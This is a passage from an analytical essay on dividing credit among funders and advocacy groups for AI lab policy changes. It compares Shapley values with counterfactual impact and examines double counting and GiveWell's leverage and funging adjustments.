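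OpenAI's reversal in May 2025 raises the same difficulty. Suppose, only for illustration, that the reversal required both the attorneys general (counted as one party) and pressure from any one of three opponents: Musk, the EyesOnOpenAI petitioners and the Not For Private Gain coalition. The attorneys general then get 75 percent of the credit and each opponent gets 8.3 percent. But two organizations, Encode and LASST, had lawyers among the signatories of the coalition's May letter. If an evaluator lists those two in place of the coalition, and either could have supplied enough pressure, the attorneys general get 80 percent and each opponent gets 5 percent. Replacing the coalition with two organizations raises its share from 8.3 to 10 percent and lowers Musk's by 3.3 points, though his role is the same.

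OpenAI might also belong on the list. Sempere describes a case in which one person kills him and another brings him back to life. If his life is worth 100 units, the killer's Shapley value is −50 and the rescuer's is +50. OpenAI's December plan could similarly be described as an act worth −100 that its opponents undid. The opponents would then get 50 points together, compared with 100 if the plan is treated as a fixed part of the background. Deciding whether to list OpenAI is therefore another form of the baseline choice discussed earlier.

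### Combinations that never happened

Once the list of parties is settled, the formula requires a value for every group they could form, including groups of one. Three parties can form seven groups, and n parties can form 2ⁿ − 1. Ferey and Dehez point out that all of these values are hypothetical except the one for the full group.

Jennings, Bonta, Musk, Encode, EyesOnOpenAI, Not For Private Gain and Public Citizen are seven outside parties that opposed or reviewed OpenAI's plan. Dividing credit among them this way requires estimating what OpenAI would have done in response to each of the 127 groups they can form, and 126 of those cases are hypothetical. Nobody has much evidence about what OpenAI would have done if, for example, only Musk and Public Citizen had objected. Estimating each party's counterfactual impact would take only seven hypothetical cases, each with one party missing, though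 even those are difficult.

Sempere acknowledges that exact calculation becomes impractical with many parties, and notes that programmers who use the Shapley value to interpret machine-learning models work with a random sample of groups instead. Sampling reduces the arithmetic, but the main obstacle here is judging what each group in the sample would have achieved.

A rough theory of the lab's decision can help more. One sentence defines version 2 (the change needed a draft plus either a campaign or an internal argument), and it determines all seven values. An evaluator can write down a few such theories and compare the resulting shares. In the OpenAI illustration, the attorneys general get 75 percent if they needed help from any one of three opponents. They get 25 percent if all four parties were necessary, or if any one of the four would have been enough. Other theories would widen the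 range. Publishing a range is still better than publishing a single share that depends on an unstated theory.

Other labs can supply some of the missing cases. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy before either AIWI's campaign or the passage of SB 53, so it seems that neither was necessary everywhere. The two together were not enough to make xAI, Google DeepMind or Meta publish their policies by late January 2026, so something inside Anthropic, such as willing staff, probably deserves a share of the credit for its publication in December 2025. Comparing labs can rule out some theories, but labs differ in too many ways for the comparison to give each cause a percentage.

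Sometimes the missing values don't affect the Shapley value. Suppose C and S are interchangeable and together made a lab adopt a policy a year earlier, which was worth 20 points. The counterfactual impact of each is 10 if each saved a separate six months, 20 if both were needed for any gain, and 0 if either alone was enough for the full year. The Shapley value of each is 10 in all three cases. This is an advantage for an evaluator who knows the total but not how the parties interacted.

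Suppose, using invented numbers, that SB 53 alone would have sped up Anthropic's publication by six months, AIWI's campaign alone by three, and both together by six. Averaging what each adds when counted first and when counted second gives the law 4.5 months and the campaign 1.5. When the parties' effects differ like this, the split depends on what the campaign would have achieved without the law, which nobody can observe.

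An evaluator must also decide what it means for a group to act alone. Sempere divides the damage from the ten GPT-2 releases equally, although the first release does all of it. In the follow-up, four people must stand on a platform to save a hundred trapped miners, and Sempere gives no credit to a fifth who joins after seeing the other four there. He counts what the latecomers could have done in the first case, but only what the latecomer added in the second. If S had won over the lab's leadership in version 2 before C started its campaign, the first approach would give C 16.7 points. The second would give C nothing and split the credit equally between R and S.

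A party's share also depends on what it could have done elsewhere. Suppose that in version 1, R could have used its time to produce 30 points on a different project. R's Shapley value would rise from 33.3 to 53.3, and C's and S's would fall to 23.3 each. Sempere considers this a strength, since a party that gives up a good alternative deserves more of the joint result. However, the evaluator then has to estimate the value of projects that never took place.

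### Funders and the groups they pay

Funders make the list of parties especially hard to settle, because a funder and its grantee can both claim to have been necessary. Suppose Redwood Research's analysis of the Hugging Face breach leads OpenAI to change a practice, and the change is worth 100 points and needed both Redwood and OpenAI's own security staff. Each gets 50 points. If Coefficient Giving, which funds Redwood, counts as a third necessary party, each gets 33.3. Redwood and Coefficient then have 66.7 between them, and OpenAI's staff have lost a third of their credit because Redwood's money came from a separate organization.

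It is also uncertain whether Coefficient was necessary. If another funder would certainly have stepped in, and the evaluator takes that funder's availability as given, Coefficient added nothing, so its share is zero. If there was a 50 percent chance that another funder would have stepped in, the average shares are 16.7 points for Coefficient and 41.7 each for Redwood and OpenAI's staff.

Sempere treats the charity evaluator GiveWell, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) and the foundation Good Ventures as one agent when he analyzes how they should coordinate with another donor. He does so largely to keep the calculation manageable. That's reasonable for organizations that make decisions together. Treating Redwood and Coefficient as one agent is harder to justify, because Redwood chooses its own research.

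One remedy Sempere considers is to fix a list of basic agents and make each organization's share the sum of its members' shares. Individual people are the obvious candidates. This would at least count Karnofsky's work once instead of under both METR and Anthropic. But a large organization would then get more credit than a small one if all its members were necessary, and Sempere is reluctant to give up talking about organizations. He also raises the idea of treating each moment of consciousness as a separate agent, though he admits nobody could calculate shares that way.

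A more practical remedy is to divide the credit in two steps. The claimants first agree on a few teams, such as OpenAI's staff and Redwood with its funder, Coefficient, and divide the total among them. Each team then decides how to divide its own share. OpenAI's staff keep their 50 points however many donors Redwood has, and Redwood and Coefficient can divide their 50 in private or leave it undivided.

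Deciding which organizations count as one team is harder when one funder pays for several of them. Suppose one foundation, F, funded both R and C in version 1, and neither could have worked without it. S gets 33.3 points if the evaluator ignores F, 25 if F counts as a fourth party, and 50 if F, R and C count as one team. Shared funding like this can't be rare in a field where one funder gives as much as Coefficient does. After the lab adopts the policy, S will want the other three counted as one team and they will want to be counted separately, so it would help to agree on the list of parties before the work begins.

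## Whether shares of credit should guide the next grant

Once R, C and S agree on who counts as a party, they can divide the credit for a policy that already exists. Some advocates of shares go further and want donors to make their next grant where their own share of the result will be largest for each dollar. Critics think a donor should ask only what her gift would change. Each side has examples in which following the other's rule wastes money or leads to deaths.

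### The case for shares

Sempere's example of Alice and Bob, who can pool their $1,000 gifts or fund separate projects, comes from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. The joint project needs both gifts, so the units of good they produce depend on both choices:

| | Bob gives to the joint project | Bob gives to a separate project |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gives to the joint project | 15 | 10 |
| Alice gives to a separate project | 10 | 20 |

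If Alice expects Bob to choose the joint project, she compares 15 units from joining him with 10 from working alone, and joins him. Bob does the same if he expects her to join, and they produce 15 units when they could have produced 20. If they went by shares, each would compare 7.5 units from the joint project with 10 from a separate one, and they would produce the full 20. Sempere adds a version with twenty people, who can each produce 10 units alone or work together on a project worth 100 units that needs all of them. Going by counterfactual impact, each person would compare 100 units with 10 and choose the joint project, although working separately would produce 200 units in all. Going by shares, they would work separately, because each person's share of the joint project is only 5 units.

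He claims, generalizing from such cases, that donors who each maximize their own share per dollar will together do the most good per dollar. His argument, which he calls informal, treats every dollar as a separate agent. Dollars go first to the projects with the highest Shapley value per dollar, then to the next best, until the money runs out. The Shapley value does not depend on who joined first, so he concludes that donors with many dollars each would fund the same projects.

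He also worries about donors who wait. Alice could wait until Bob has paid for half of the joint project, then complete it and claim all 15 units. If Bob has the same idea, neither of them gives. If credit is divided into shares, she gains nothing by going last.

Shah's example is weaker than it looks, though, because Alice makes the wrong choice only if she misjudges what Bob will do. Let p be the chance that Bob gives to the joint project. If Alice gives to it too, she can expect 15p + 10(1 − p) units on average, and if she funds a separate project, she can expect 10p + 20(1 − p). The joint project is better only if p is more than two thirds. If Alice has no idea what Bob will do and sets p at one half, she should fund a separate project, which gives 15 units on average against 12.5.

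*Counterfactual credit assignment* describes a similar trap in which one person moves first. Alice and Bob each press a red or a green button. They save 3 chickens if both press red, 4 if both press green, and 2 if they press different buttons. Alice is 99 percent sure that Bob will press red, so she presses red, and then he does too. But Bob sees her choice before making his. If she had pressed green, he would have pressed green too, to save 4 chickens instead of 2. Alice's mistake was to treat his choice as fixed when it depended on hers.

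### Three teams and one vaccine

Manheim (2023), in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, argues that counterfactual reasoning makes altruists compete with people who share their goals. He is writing about effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and time. They often prefer that someone else pay for a project, because that leaves them more money for other things. When nearly everyone shares a goal, such as preventing pandemics, he thinks effective altruists should maximize the good done rather than the good they can claim credit for.

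Manheim's main example is the development of Covid-19 vaccines. Suppose three teams each have an independent 50 percent chance of success. The chance that a given team is the only one to succeed is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. The three figures add up to 37.5 percent, but the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5 percent. He points out that if a working vaccine were worth only three times the bar for funding, each team would look like a bad investment, and nobody would fund any of them.

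A commenter on Manheim's essay replied that the 12.5 percent figure is correct only if the other two teams are certain to try. If they are also deciding whether to go ahead, each team needs a different number. And if all three want the same thing, they can talk to each other and choose the best plan for the group. The commenter tried this with a vaccine worth 8 units and programs that cost 2 units each. The table adds Manheim's case, taking the vaccine to be worth 3 and each program to cost 1:

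| Teams that try | Chance of at least one success | Net value: vaccine worth 3, each program costs 1 | Net value: vaccine worth 8, each program costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.25 | 2 |
| 3 | 87.5% | −0.375 | 1 |

Deciding by shares of credit leads to the wrong number of teams in both Manheim's case and the commenter's. In the commenter's case, the vaccine is worth 8 and the best plan is one or two teams, which gives the group 2 units of net value. With three teams, each team's share of the net value is a third of a unit, so all three go ahead and the group gets only 1 unit. (The commenter first got the shares wrong and accepted another reader's correction.) In Manheim's case, the vaccine is worth 3 and the best plan is one team. With three teams, each share is −0.125, so none goes ahead, which is the result Manheim wanted to avoid. A share averages over all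 the teams, so it doesn't show whether the third team is worth its cost.

The commenter who corrected the calculation also objected that a positive share shows only that joining beats doing nothing, and that teams should compare it with their other options. That comparison would help if another option returned more than the team's share of credit. In the commenter's example, each team gets about 1.17 units of credit per unit spent, so a team whose next best project returned 1.1 per unit would still join, even though as the third team it would add only 0.5 per unit.

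Manheim eventually agreed in the comments that Shapley values were "the wrong tool". But he kept his complaint, and thought that telling people to model counterfactuals better amounted to telling them to "get the correct answer". His objection is fair, because a funder that misjudges how others will respond can do real damage even with a good formula.

### Parfit's rescue missions

The best-known objections to shares are much older than this debate. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) against the "Share-of-the-Total View," which holds that each person who helps produce a benefit counts as producing an equal part of it.

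In one of his cases, floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and four people are ready to stand on a platform and raise the lift that will save them. I could join them as an unneeded fifth, or go elsewhere and save ten other people by myself. If I join, my share is 100 / 5 = 20 lives. If I choose by share, I join because twenty is more than ten, but the miners would have been saved without me, and the ten other people die.

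In another case, the mission needs me and three others to save a hundred people, and nobody can replace any of us. Alone, I could save fifty people somewhere else. My share of the joint rescue is 100 / 4 = 25 lives, so I leave to save the fifty, and the hundred die.

Parfit tries to repair the view. In the case with the spare rescuer, my arrival cuts each of the other four shares from 25 lives to 20. If I subtract those losses, my contribution is 20 − (4 × 5) = 0, and I rightly go and save the ten. Subtracting losses doesn't help when all four of us are necessary, because my joining takes nothing from anyone. I must also add the 3 × 25 = 75 lives that I make it possible for the other three to save, which brings my contribution to 100, and I rightly stay. But each of the others also has a contribution of 100, so these numbers are counterfactual impacts rather than shares. Parfit says the repaired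 view amounts to doing whatever saves the most lives.

A donor who goes by shares can make both mistakes when choosing between C and X. In version 1 of the lab example, C's share is 33.3 points for $1 million, and X yields 40. The donor gives to X, gains 40 points and loses the policy, which was worth 100. In version 2, C's share is 16.7 points. If X yielded only 10, the donor would fund C's campaign and give up X's 10 points, even though the campaign changes nothing when S is going to speak up anyway.

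### Testing Sempere's argument

Suppose a donor has $5,000 and two options. One project would save three lives, but another donor is 99.9 percent certain to fund it, and a second $5,000 would add nothing. The other project would save one life and has no other donor. Giving to the first adds 0.001 × 3 = 0.003 lives on average, and giving to the second adds 1. But if both donors pay for the first project, each can claim half of three lives. A donor who goes by shares would therefore count about 1.5 lives for the first project and 1 for the second, and choose the first even though her money would be expected to save more lives in the second.

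This is a counterexample to Sempere's general claim. If each dollar is treated as an agent, as he does, and all $10,000 goes to the first project, each dollar gets credit for 0.0003 lives. A $5,000 gift moved to the second project would get only 0.0002 lives per dollar, so neither donor moves their gift. Both have maximized their own share of credit, but together they save three lives instead of four. Sempere's argument assumes that donors stop funding a project when it has enough money. Shares of credit don't make them stop, because the surplus dollars still get credit for lives saved by the rest.

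Using shares of credit as a guide can fail in the other direction too. In the example with twenty people, the group gains if everyone leaves the joint project at once. If only one person leaves, the total falls from 100 units to 10, even though her own share rises from 5 to 10.

Sempere answers Parfit by applying the Shapley formula to everything each group could do, including saving people elsewhere, and gets the right result in both rescues. In the case with the spare rescuer, my Shapley value is 28 lives if I go and save the ten, and 26 if I stay. When all four of us are necessary, it is 62.5 if I join and 50 if I leave. The method also handles the $5,000 gift. If the other donor is sure to give, the first donor's Shapley value is 1.5 lives for duplicating the gift and 2 for funding the other project.

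This works because my decision changes only what the full group achieves, and with n people, each gets an nth of any change in that total. The difference between 28 and 26 is a fifth of the ten extra lives, and the difference between 62.5 and 50 is a quarter of the fifty. My Shapley value is therefore highest exactly when the total is highest. Shares are safe to use this way, but I could have compared the totals directly, without the formula.

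### Agreeing on a plan first

Counterfactual reasoning still needs a defense against Shah's example. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), an essay defending Parfit, imagines four people who can save a hundred lives together or fifty each on their own. It looks as if each should join the joint mission, because 100 is more than 50, and then they would save 100 people instead of 200. The essay answers that each person has to ask what the others would really do. If one stays out and the rest see that the mission is hopeless, they will save fifty each, so staying out leads to 200. Joining is best only if the other three will go on the mission regardless, and in that case it really is best, since it saves a hundred people instead of fifty. (The essay gives 200 and 100 here, which doesn't fit its own example.)

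That defends the rule, but four strangers who each wrongly expect the others to join will still lose a hundred lives. Parfit argued in 1984 that someone who did the best thing available to her alone may still have acted wrongly, if she belonged to a group that could have done better and she could have persuaded it to do so.

Parfit later changed his mind about part of this. His rough draft *What We Together Do* (1988) says that we never need to appeal to the effects of what groups do. Your act is part of the circumstances when I ask what I should do, but not when I ask what *we* should do. Since only individuals make decisions, each of us should predict what the other will do and act on that. If we both want the best outcome and know this about each other, we can usually predict that the other will aim for it. In her talk *Doing good together*, Hilary Greaves similarly accepts the need for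 coordination but denies that we must treat groups as agents.

A funder's first step, then, is to find out what other funders plan and whether they would change those plans. Manifund lists thirteen main AI safety funders, few enough to compare plans before each round of grants. If two of them were about to fund the same campaign, they could agree that one will fund it and the other will fund something else, without working out anyone's share of the credit.

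The problem is harder when the funders want different things. Sempere discusses a 2014 case in which a donor told GiveWell they planned to give $1 million to SCI, a program that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should get $6 million in all, and the donor thought $8 million. If GiveWell took the gift into account, it would steer other money away, and SCI would end up with $6 million. If the donor kept quiet until everyone else had given, SCI would get $7 million, so donors who expect this have a reason to hide their plans.

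Sempere proposes that each side get what it could have achieved alone plus half of what they gain by cooperating. Assuming the donor had no good alternative, that means $500,000 for SCI and $500,000 for GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people and was GiveWell's preferred use of further money. SCI ends up with $6.5 million. GiveWell had settled on the same split, which Sempere considers too harsh on a donor who did have a good alternative. The shares are useful here because the two sides have to bargain, and each needs some assurance that it won't lose the whole gift by being honest.

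### Whose decision is still open?

Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 to the joint project. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Sempere quotes, points out that Alice can now produce 15 units by completing it or 10 by funding something else. If she simply compares shares, she counts 7.5 units for the joint project against 10 for the alternative, so she leaves the project Bob paid for unfinished. Ord suggests applying shares only to people whose decisions are still "live". This would exclude people who have already given and people who certainly will, say because they love the charity for family reasons.

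Sempere objects that this invites manipulation. If Bob knows that Alice will treat his commitments as fixed, he can commit early to his favorite charity and draw her money away from a better one. Other donors would learn to do the same and race to commit first. He thinks the disagreement is about decision theory. Ord seems to hold that Alice should look only at what her choice will cause from now on. Sempere prefers theories on which she should follow the policy that works out best when others can predict it, even if it sometimes leaves a half-funded project unfinished.

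Manheim has a less philosophical reason for treating more decisions as still open. A big funder gives every year, and others adjust to what it did last time. Even if it seems to be giving last this year, its choice will affect what they do next year. This applies much more to Coefficient Giving than to someone with $5,000.

Some decisions that affect lab policy clearly don't depend on what a donor does. In April 2025, a donor considering whether to fund another opponent of OpenAI's restructuring could take Musk's lawsuit as given, since no grant to a campaign group was likely to make him drop it. But if another foundation was considering the same grant, a phone call might have changed its decision.

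### Paying for past results

The 2026 essay attacks the philosopher Leif Wenar, who asked whether a donor deserves all the credit for saving a boy from malaria when other people developed the bed net and his mother chose to use it. A commenter on the essay replied that Wenar was talking about how to assign credit, while Parfit was talking about how to decide what to do. That seems right, because the donor can be correct that the boy would have died without her gift even if the mother has a claim to some of the praise.

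When the credit is money, somebody has to divide a fixed sum. Sempere asks how to split a $1 million bounty between two killers who fire at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed the target. Neither killer changed the outcome, so a rule based on counterfactual impact would pay neither of them. He also recommends paying forecasters in tournaments in proportion to their Shapley values. This gives them a reason to pool what they know, whereas under some scoring rules a forecaster does better by misleading the others.

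Christiano (2014) proposed a market for past good deeds in *Certificates of impact*. Anyone who does something good can issue a certificate for it and sell all or part of that certificate, and buyers treat owning the certificate as equivalent to having done the deed. For example, investors might fund work on a malaria vaccine in exchange for part of the certificate, then sell it to a philanthropist if the vaccine succeeds. She would pay as much as she would have paid to develop the vaccine herself, had she known then what she knows now.

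Each deed has only one valid certificate, so R, C and S couldn't each sell a buyer the whole policy. They would have to agree on shares first, much as business partners divide a profit, and they would still need a rule for doing so. The buyer's money may also have little effect on what work gets done. Christiano worries about physicists who would have done some useful cosmology anyway and could now sell certificates for it, though he suspects the market would also bring about a lot of cheap good work that nobody currently does.

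The nonprofit Noora Health tried something similar when it auctioned a digital token, which the technology investor Paul Graham bought for cryptocurrency worth $5.23 million at the time. According to *Certificate of impact*, this differed slightly from Christiano's idea because the bidders were paying for future impact. The same page describes a proposal for an organization that would fund valuable projects only after seeing their results. In AI safety, *Being an individual alignment grantmaker* says its author intends to sell the impact of successful grants if a market for it appears, and to use the proceeds for more grants. The author had committed about $200,000 over two years.

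### What each payment rule rewards

Suppose a funder promises $5 million for the lab policy once it exists, or $50,000 a point. She could pay each party for its counterfactual impact, for its Shapley value, or for whatever it added at the moment it joined. If R joined first, then C, then S, the payments would be:

| Payment rule | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual impact | $5 million each, $15 million in all | R: $5 million; C and S: nothing |
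| Shapley value | $1.67 million each | R: $3.33 million; C and S: $0.83 million each |
| Value added on joining | S: $5 million; R and C: nothing | C: $5 million; R and S: nothing |

Paying for counterfactual impact costs three times the budget in version 1. In version 2, it helpfully gives a group no reason to join an effort that doesn't need it. But C and S may both foresee that they will get nothing if both act, so both stay away and the lab never adopts R's draft. The funder would do better to hire one of them in advance. The rule is also open to fraud. Sempere poses a puzzle about a killer and a rescuer who brings the victim back to life. Ozzie Gooen comments that the rescuer would have a large positive impact and the killer none, so the two could repeat the trick a hundred times and ask for payment each time. Similarly, a lab could announce a terrible plan so that a friendly critic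 could collect the reward for stopping it.

If a funder pays each party for what it added when it joined, that rewards whoever completes the set. In version 1, all three parties would prefer to go last, so R has no reason to start writing.

Shapley payments stay within the budget and remove the advantage of going last, but they attract groups to crowded efforts. If another campaign group joined in version 2 and could have supplied the pressure by itself, its share would be 8.3 points, or about $417,000. It would profit if its campaign cost less than that, even though the lab would have adopted the policy without it.

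Shapley payments can also fail to cover the costs of a party that everyone needs. In version 1, R would receive $1.67 million for a draft that cost $2 million, so a research group that depended on the prize wouldn't write it. The funder can avoid this by covering costs first and dividing only what is left. The policy is worth $5 million to her and costs $3 million, which leaves $2 million, or $667,000 for each party. R then receives $2.67 million, C $1.67 million and S $667,000. They would need to settle this before R starts work, because once R has spent its $2 million, S could gain $1 million at R's expense by insisting on equal thirds of the prize.

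## How double counting distorts comparisons of cost-effectiveness

A donor who compares organizations by how much good they do per dollar can count one policy several times without noticing, because she isn't dividing a fixed sum among them, as a funder who promised a prize for the finished policy would be. She might add the same benefit twice when she totals what her grants achieved, or divide the whole benefit by one party's costs when others also spent money on it. She might also judge two linked grants separately, each on the assumption that the other will go ahead.

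### Three million dollars in version 1

Suppose a donor has $3 million to give in version 1, where the lab adopts the policy only if R, C and S all do their part. S will argue for the policy whatever the donor does. R wants $2 million and C wants $1 million, and each truthfully tells her that the lab would adopt nothing without its work. X can use all $3 million.

| What the donor counts | Points | Cost | Points per $1 million |
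|---|---|---|---|
| R's own claim | 100 | $2 million | 50 |
| C's own claim | 100 | $1 million | 100 |
| Both claims added together | 200 | $3 million | 66.7 |
| What R and C achieve together | 100 | $3 million | 33.3 |
| X | 120 | $3 million | 40 |

R and C each look better than X, but funding both gives the donor 100 points, while X would have given her 120.

R's figure of 50 and C's figure of 100 each leave out the other group's costs. The figure of 66.7 includes all the costs but counts the policy twice. She could correct that by listing the policy once, which gives 33.3. But she may never calculate a figure for the pair. If she reviews R's application in March and C's in May, and assumes each time that the other group will get its money, she will approve both.

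Reviewing the grants separately sets the standard too low. R's grant looks worthwhile if the policy is worth more than 80 points, which is what X would achieve with R's $2 million, and C's looks worthwhile if the policy is worth more than 40. Together, the grants are worthwhile only if the policy is worth more than 120. So if it is worth between 80 and 120 points, she approves both grants even though X would have achieved more with the same money. The gap grows with the number of groups. If a policy needed five groups at $1 million each, every grant would look worthwhile once the policy was worth 40 points, but the policy would have to be worth 200 to justify all five.

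The donor can avoid this by comparing complete ways to spend the money:

| How she spends $3 million | Points |
|---|---|
| All of it on X | 120 |
| $2 million on R and $1 million on C | 100 |
| $1 million on C and $2 million on X | 80 |
| $2 million on R and $1 million on X | 40 |

### When R already has its money

Now suppose another donor has already paid for R's draft, and our donor has $1 million left to give. C would add 100 points and X would add 40, so she should fund C. It doesn't matter that the pair was a poor use of $3 million, because she can't get R's $2 million back.

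If the evaluator goes by credit shares, she wrongly gives to X rather than C, as in the earlier choice between them, because C's share is only 33.3 points. But if she doesn't know about S, C's share rises to 50 and she funds C. Her choice then depends on whether somebody noticed S's argument inside the lab, even though S would have made it either way.

Shares don't reliably help with the original $3 million either. With S on the list, R gets 16.7 points per $1 million and C gets 33.3. Both are below X, so she gives everything to X, which is correct. With S left off, R gets 25 and C gets 50, so she funds C and gives the rest to X. C then campaigns for a policy nobody has drafted, and her total is 80 points.

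Even the correct answer is partly luck, because S cost donors nothing, and giving it a third of the credit removes a third of the benefit from the calculation but none of the cost. R and C together get 66.7 points of credit for $3 million, or 22.2 per $1 million, when they actually deliver 33.3 per $1 million. If X yielded 30 points instead of 40, R and C would be the better choice, but X would still look better under this division of credit.

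### Four groups and one donation

Joey Savoie of Charity Science, a nonprofit that raised money for charities and helped start new ones, warned about double counting in 2018. He imagined somebody who first hears about effective giving from Charity Science, then reads posts by Giving What We Can and The Life You Can Save, signs both groups' giving pledges, and gives $1,000 to GiveWell. Each of the four organizations may have spent $500 on this, and each reports that it raised two dollars for every dollar it spent, although together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

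All four reports could be accurate. If the woman would have given nothing had any one of the four organizations been absent, each added $1,000 for $500, taking the other three as given. Averaging the four ratios doesn't reveal the problem, because the average is also two to one. Finding the combined ratio requires adding up the four costs and counting the gift once.

Savoie compared this to a problem at the World Health Organization in the 1990s, where separate teams estimated deaths from different diseases. A staff member found that the estimates for malaria, diarrhea, tuberculosis and measles in one poorer country added up to more than the country's total deaths. He could catch the error because he had an independent figure for that total. Donations can be checked in a similar way if charities share their records. Nobody has an independent figure for the good done by changes in lab policy,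 so an evaluator has to trace each claim back to a particular change.

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours replied with a smaller example. GiveWell spends $6 on research, The Life You Can Save spends $6 promoting it, and they raise $10, which neither could have raised without the other. If GiveWell will do the research anyway, a donor who pays only for the promotion turns $6 into $10, while a donor who pays for both turns $12 into $10. Todd concluded that a donor large enough to fund both should evaluate them together, and suggested that a fund supporting many connected groups might calculate one figure for its whole portfolio.

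It's harder to know what to do when GiveWell hasn't decided yet. Suppose it will do the research only if somebody is going to promote it. By paying for the promotion, the donor also causes GiveWell to spend $6, and a commenter pointed out that the result depends on where that money comes from:

- If GiveWell raises it from someone who would otherwise have done no good with it, the donor has still turned $6 into $10.
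- If it comes from someone who would have given the $6 to the same charities anyway, the net gain is $10 − $6 = $4. The donor would have done better to give her own $6 to those charities directly.
- If GiveWell takes it from another research project that would have raised $9, the net gain is only $1.

So a donor considering C in the lab example has to ask whether her grant will cause someone else to fund R, and what that person would otherwise have done with the money.

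### How GiveWell counts a partner's costs

GiveWell has had to answer this question for years because many of the programs it recommends also use government money. It uses "leverage" to mean drawing in other people's money and "funging" to mean displacing it. GiveWell explains its method with the example of a charity that spends $5,000 on magic pills, which causes a government to spend another $5,000 distributing them. The pills save 1,000 lives. The government would otherwise have used its $5,000 to save 250 lives.

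| Method | Costs counted | Lives counted | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everyone's costs (GiveWell in 2011) | $10,000 | 1,000 | $10 |
| Count half the government's costs (2014 to 2016) | $7,500 | 1,000 | $7.50 |
| Count the charity's costs and subtract the 250 lives (from late 2017) | $5,000 | 750 | about $6.67 |
| Count the charity's costs and all the lives | $5,000 | 1,000 | $5 |

GiveWell used the first three methods at different times. The last row leaves out the government's money, as a charity does when it divides the whole benefit by its own budget.

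GiveWell originally counted everyone's costs because that was simple and hard to manipulate, and because it didn't think it understood leverage well enough to do better. It later began to discount some costs. For example, it counted half the value of the time teachers spent giving out deworming pills, and left out what drug companies spent on donated pills. By the end of 2016, these adjustments were hard to find and check because some were hidden in the estimated cost of a treatment. GiveWell then decided to openly estimate, for every charity, how likely it was to change what other funders spent and how much good their money would have done elsewhere. It thinks this best reflects what a charity causes, though it acknowledges the estimates involve more guesswork than most of its analysis.

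The correct figure is $5 rather than $6.67 if the government would have spent its $5,000 on the pill program whatever the charity did, and only the pills were missing, because the donation then caused no loss elsewhere. For the same reason, a donor can ignore R's costs once R has its money, but it is a mistake to ignore a partner's costs while the partner is still deciding.

The choice of method can change how charities compare. GiveWell found that its new method made the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a deworming charity, look twice as cost-effective as it did with everyone's costs counted equally. Governments and drug companies paid for about 60 percent of its programs, and GiveWell thought most of that money would otherwise have done less good. The same change made the Against Malaria Foundation look 20 percent less cost-effective, mainly because other funders might have paid for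 some of its bed nets. Together, these changes raised the deworming charity's estimated cost-effectiveness relative to the malaria charity's by a factor of 2.5.

A donor who divided the value of the October 2025 conditions on OpenAI's restructuring by the budget of the Not For Private Gain coalition would leave out what Delaware spent on outside lawyers and financial advisers. But Attorney General Jennings opened her review six months before the coalition's first letter, so the coalition didn't cause most of that spending. The donor should add to the coalition's budget only the cost of the extra official work its letters caused, and credit the coalition only with what the letters added to the terms the attorneys general would have won without them.

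### What GiveWell does now

GiveWell still uses separate adjustments for leverage and funging. These are examples from its published analyses:

| Program | Leverage | Funging |
|---|---|---|
| Bed nets in Nigeria | 0% | −15% |
| Vitamin A supplements in Guinea | −2% | about −25% |
| Malaria medicine for children | −0.3% | −43% |

The figures come from GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation*, *Helen Keller Intl* (2025) and *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention*. Drawing in other people's money can lower a charity's score, which fits the pill example, where GiveWell subtracts the lives the government would have saved with its $5,000. In these examples, the risk of displacing another funder matters much more.

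Displaced money isn't wasted, because the other funder can spend it on something else. GiveWell's *Vitamin A Supplementation* estimates that a dollar for the program in Guinea produces 0.060 units of value, and that UNICEF, the funder most likely to step in, would get 0.012 units from a dollar spent elsewhere. If there were a 30 percent chance that UNICEF would have paid, the expected value of a donated dollar would be:

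0.70 × 0.060 + 0.30 × 0.012 = 0.0456 units

That is 24 percent less than 0.060. The probability can vary widely from place to place. According to GiveWell's *The fungibility question*, there was a 20 percent chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would replace GiveWell's money in Sokoto, a state in Nigeria, and a 65 percent chance in Togo. This is one important reason GiveWell rated the same medicine at about 30 times its benchmark (the good done by giving cash to poor people) in Sokoto and about 11 times in Togo. A GiveWell employee told a reader that such probabilities are "necessarily subjective guesses". GiveWell has sometimes tested them by checking whether programs it declined to fund found money elsewhere. A funder of AI policy work could do the same with the campaigns it turned down.

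The calculation works for C too. Suppose R already has its money, and there is an even chance that another donor would fund C if our donor didn't. If our donor does fund C, the other donor gives the $1 million to X instead. A grant to C is then worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70 points, still more than the 40 from giving to X herself.

GiveWell's bed net grant also shows how far a grant's label can be from its effect. GiveWell recommended $96 million in December 2024, and about $46 million of it pays for campaigns in four Nigerian states. But an American government program was supporting campaigns in ten states, and GiveWell thought it would have stretched out its schedule before dropping any of them. GiveWell therefore estimates that the grant shortens the wait between campaigns in all ten states from about 48 to 55 months to about 40. If the charity reported four states' worth of protected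 children, and the American program reported the children in all ten, they would count many of the same children twice. (GiveWell made these estimates before the United States cut its aid in 2025, which probably left fewer funders able to step in.)

In Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the grant would pay for about $10 million of nets, but nobody had agreed to pay for delivering them. The Against Malaria Foundation thought promising the nets would make another funder more likely to cover delivery. That funder's local team agreed, but doubted it would have the money. GiveWell made this part of the grant conditional on someone paying for delivery.

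A donor could make her grant to R conditional on someone funding C in the same way, so that she never pays for a draft with no campaign behind it. But she would still have to work out whether the pair is worth funding. In version 1, the grant would look worthwhile because her $2 million would bring 100 points, compared with 80 from X. The pair falls behind X only when she also counts the 40 points that C's funder could have produced by giving the other $1 million to X.

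### Which organizations look better than they are

Double counting favors organizations that contributed to public changes requiring many groups, because each group can claim the whole result and compare it with only its own budget. If a policy needed five groups with about the same costs, each group's report makes it look five times as cost-effective as it was.

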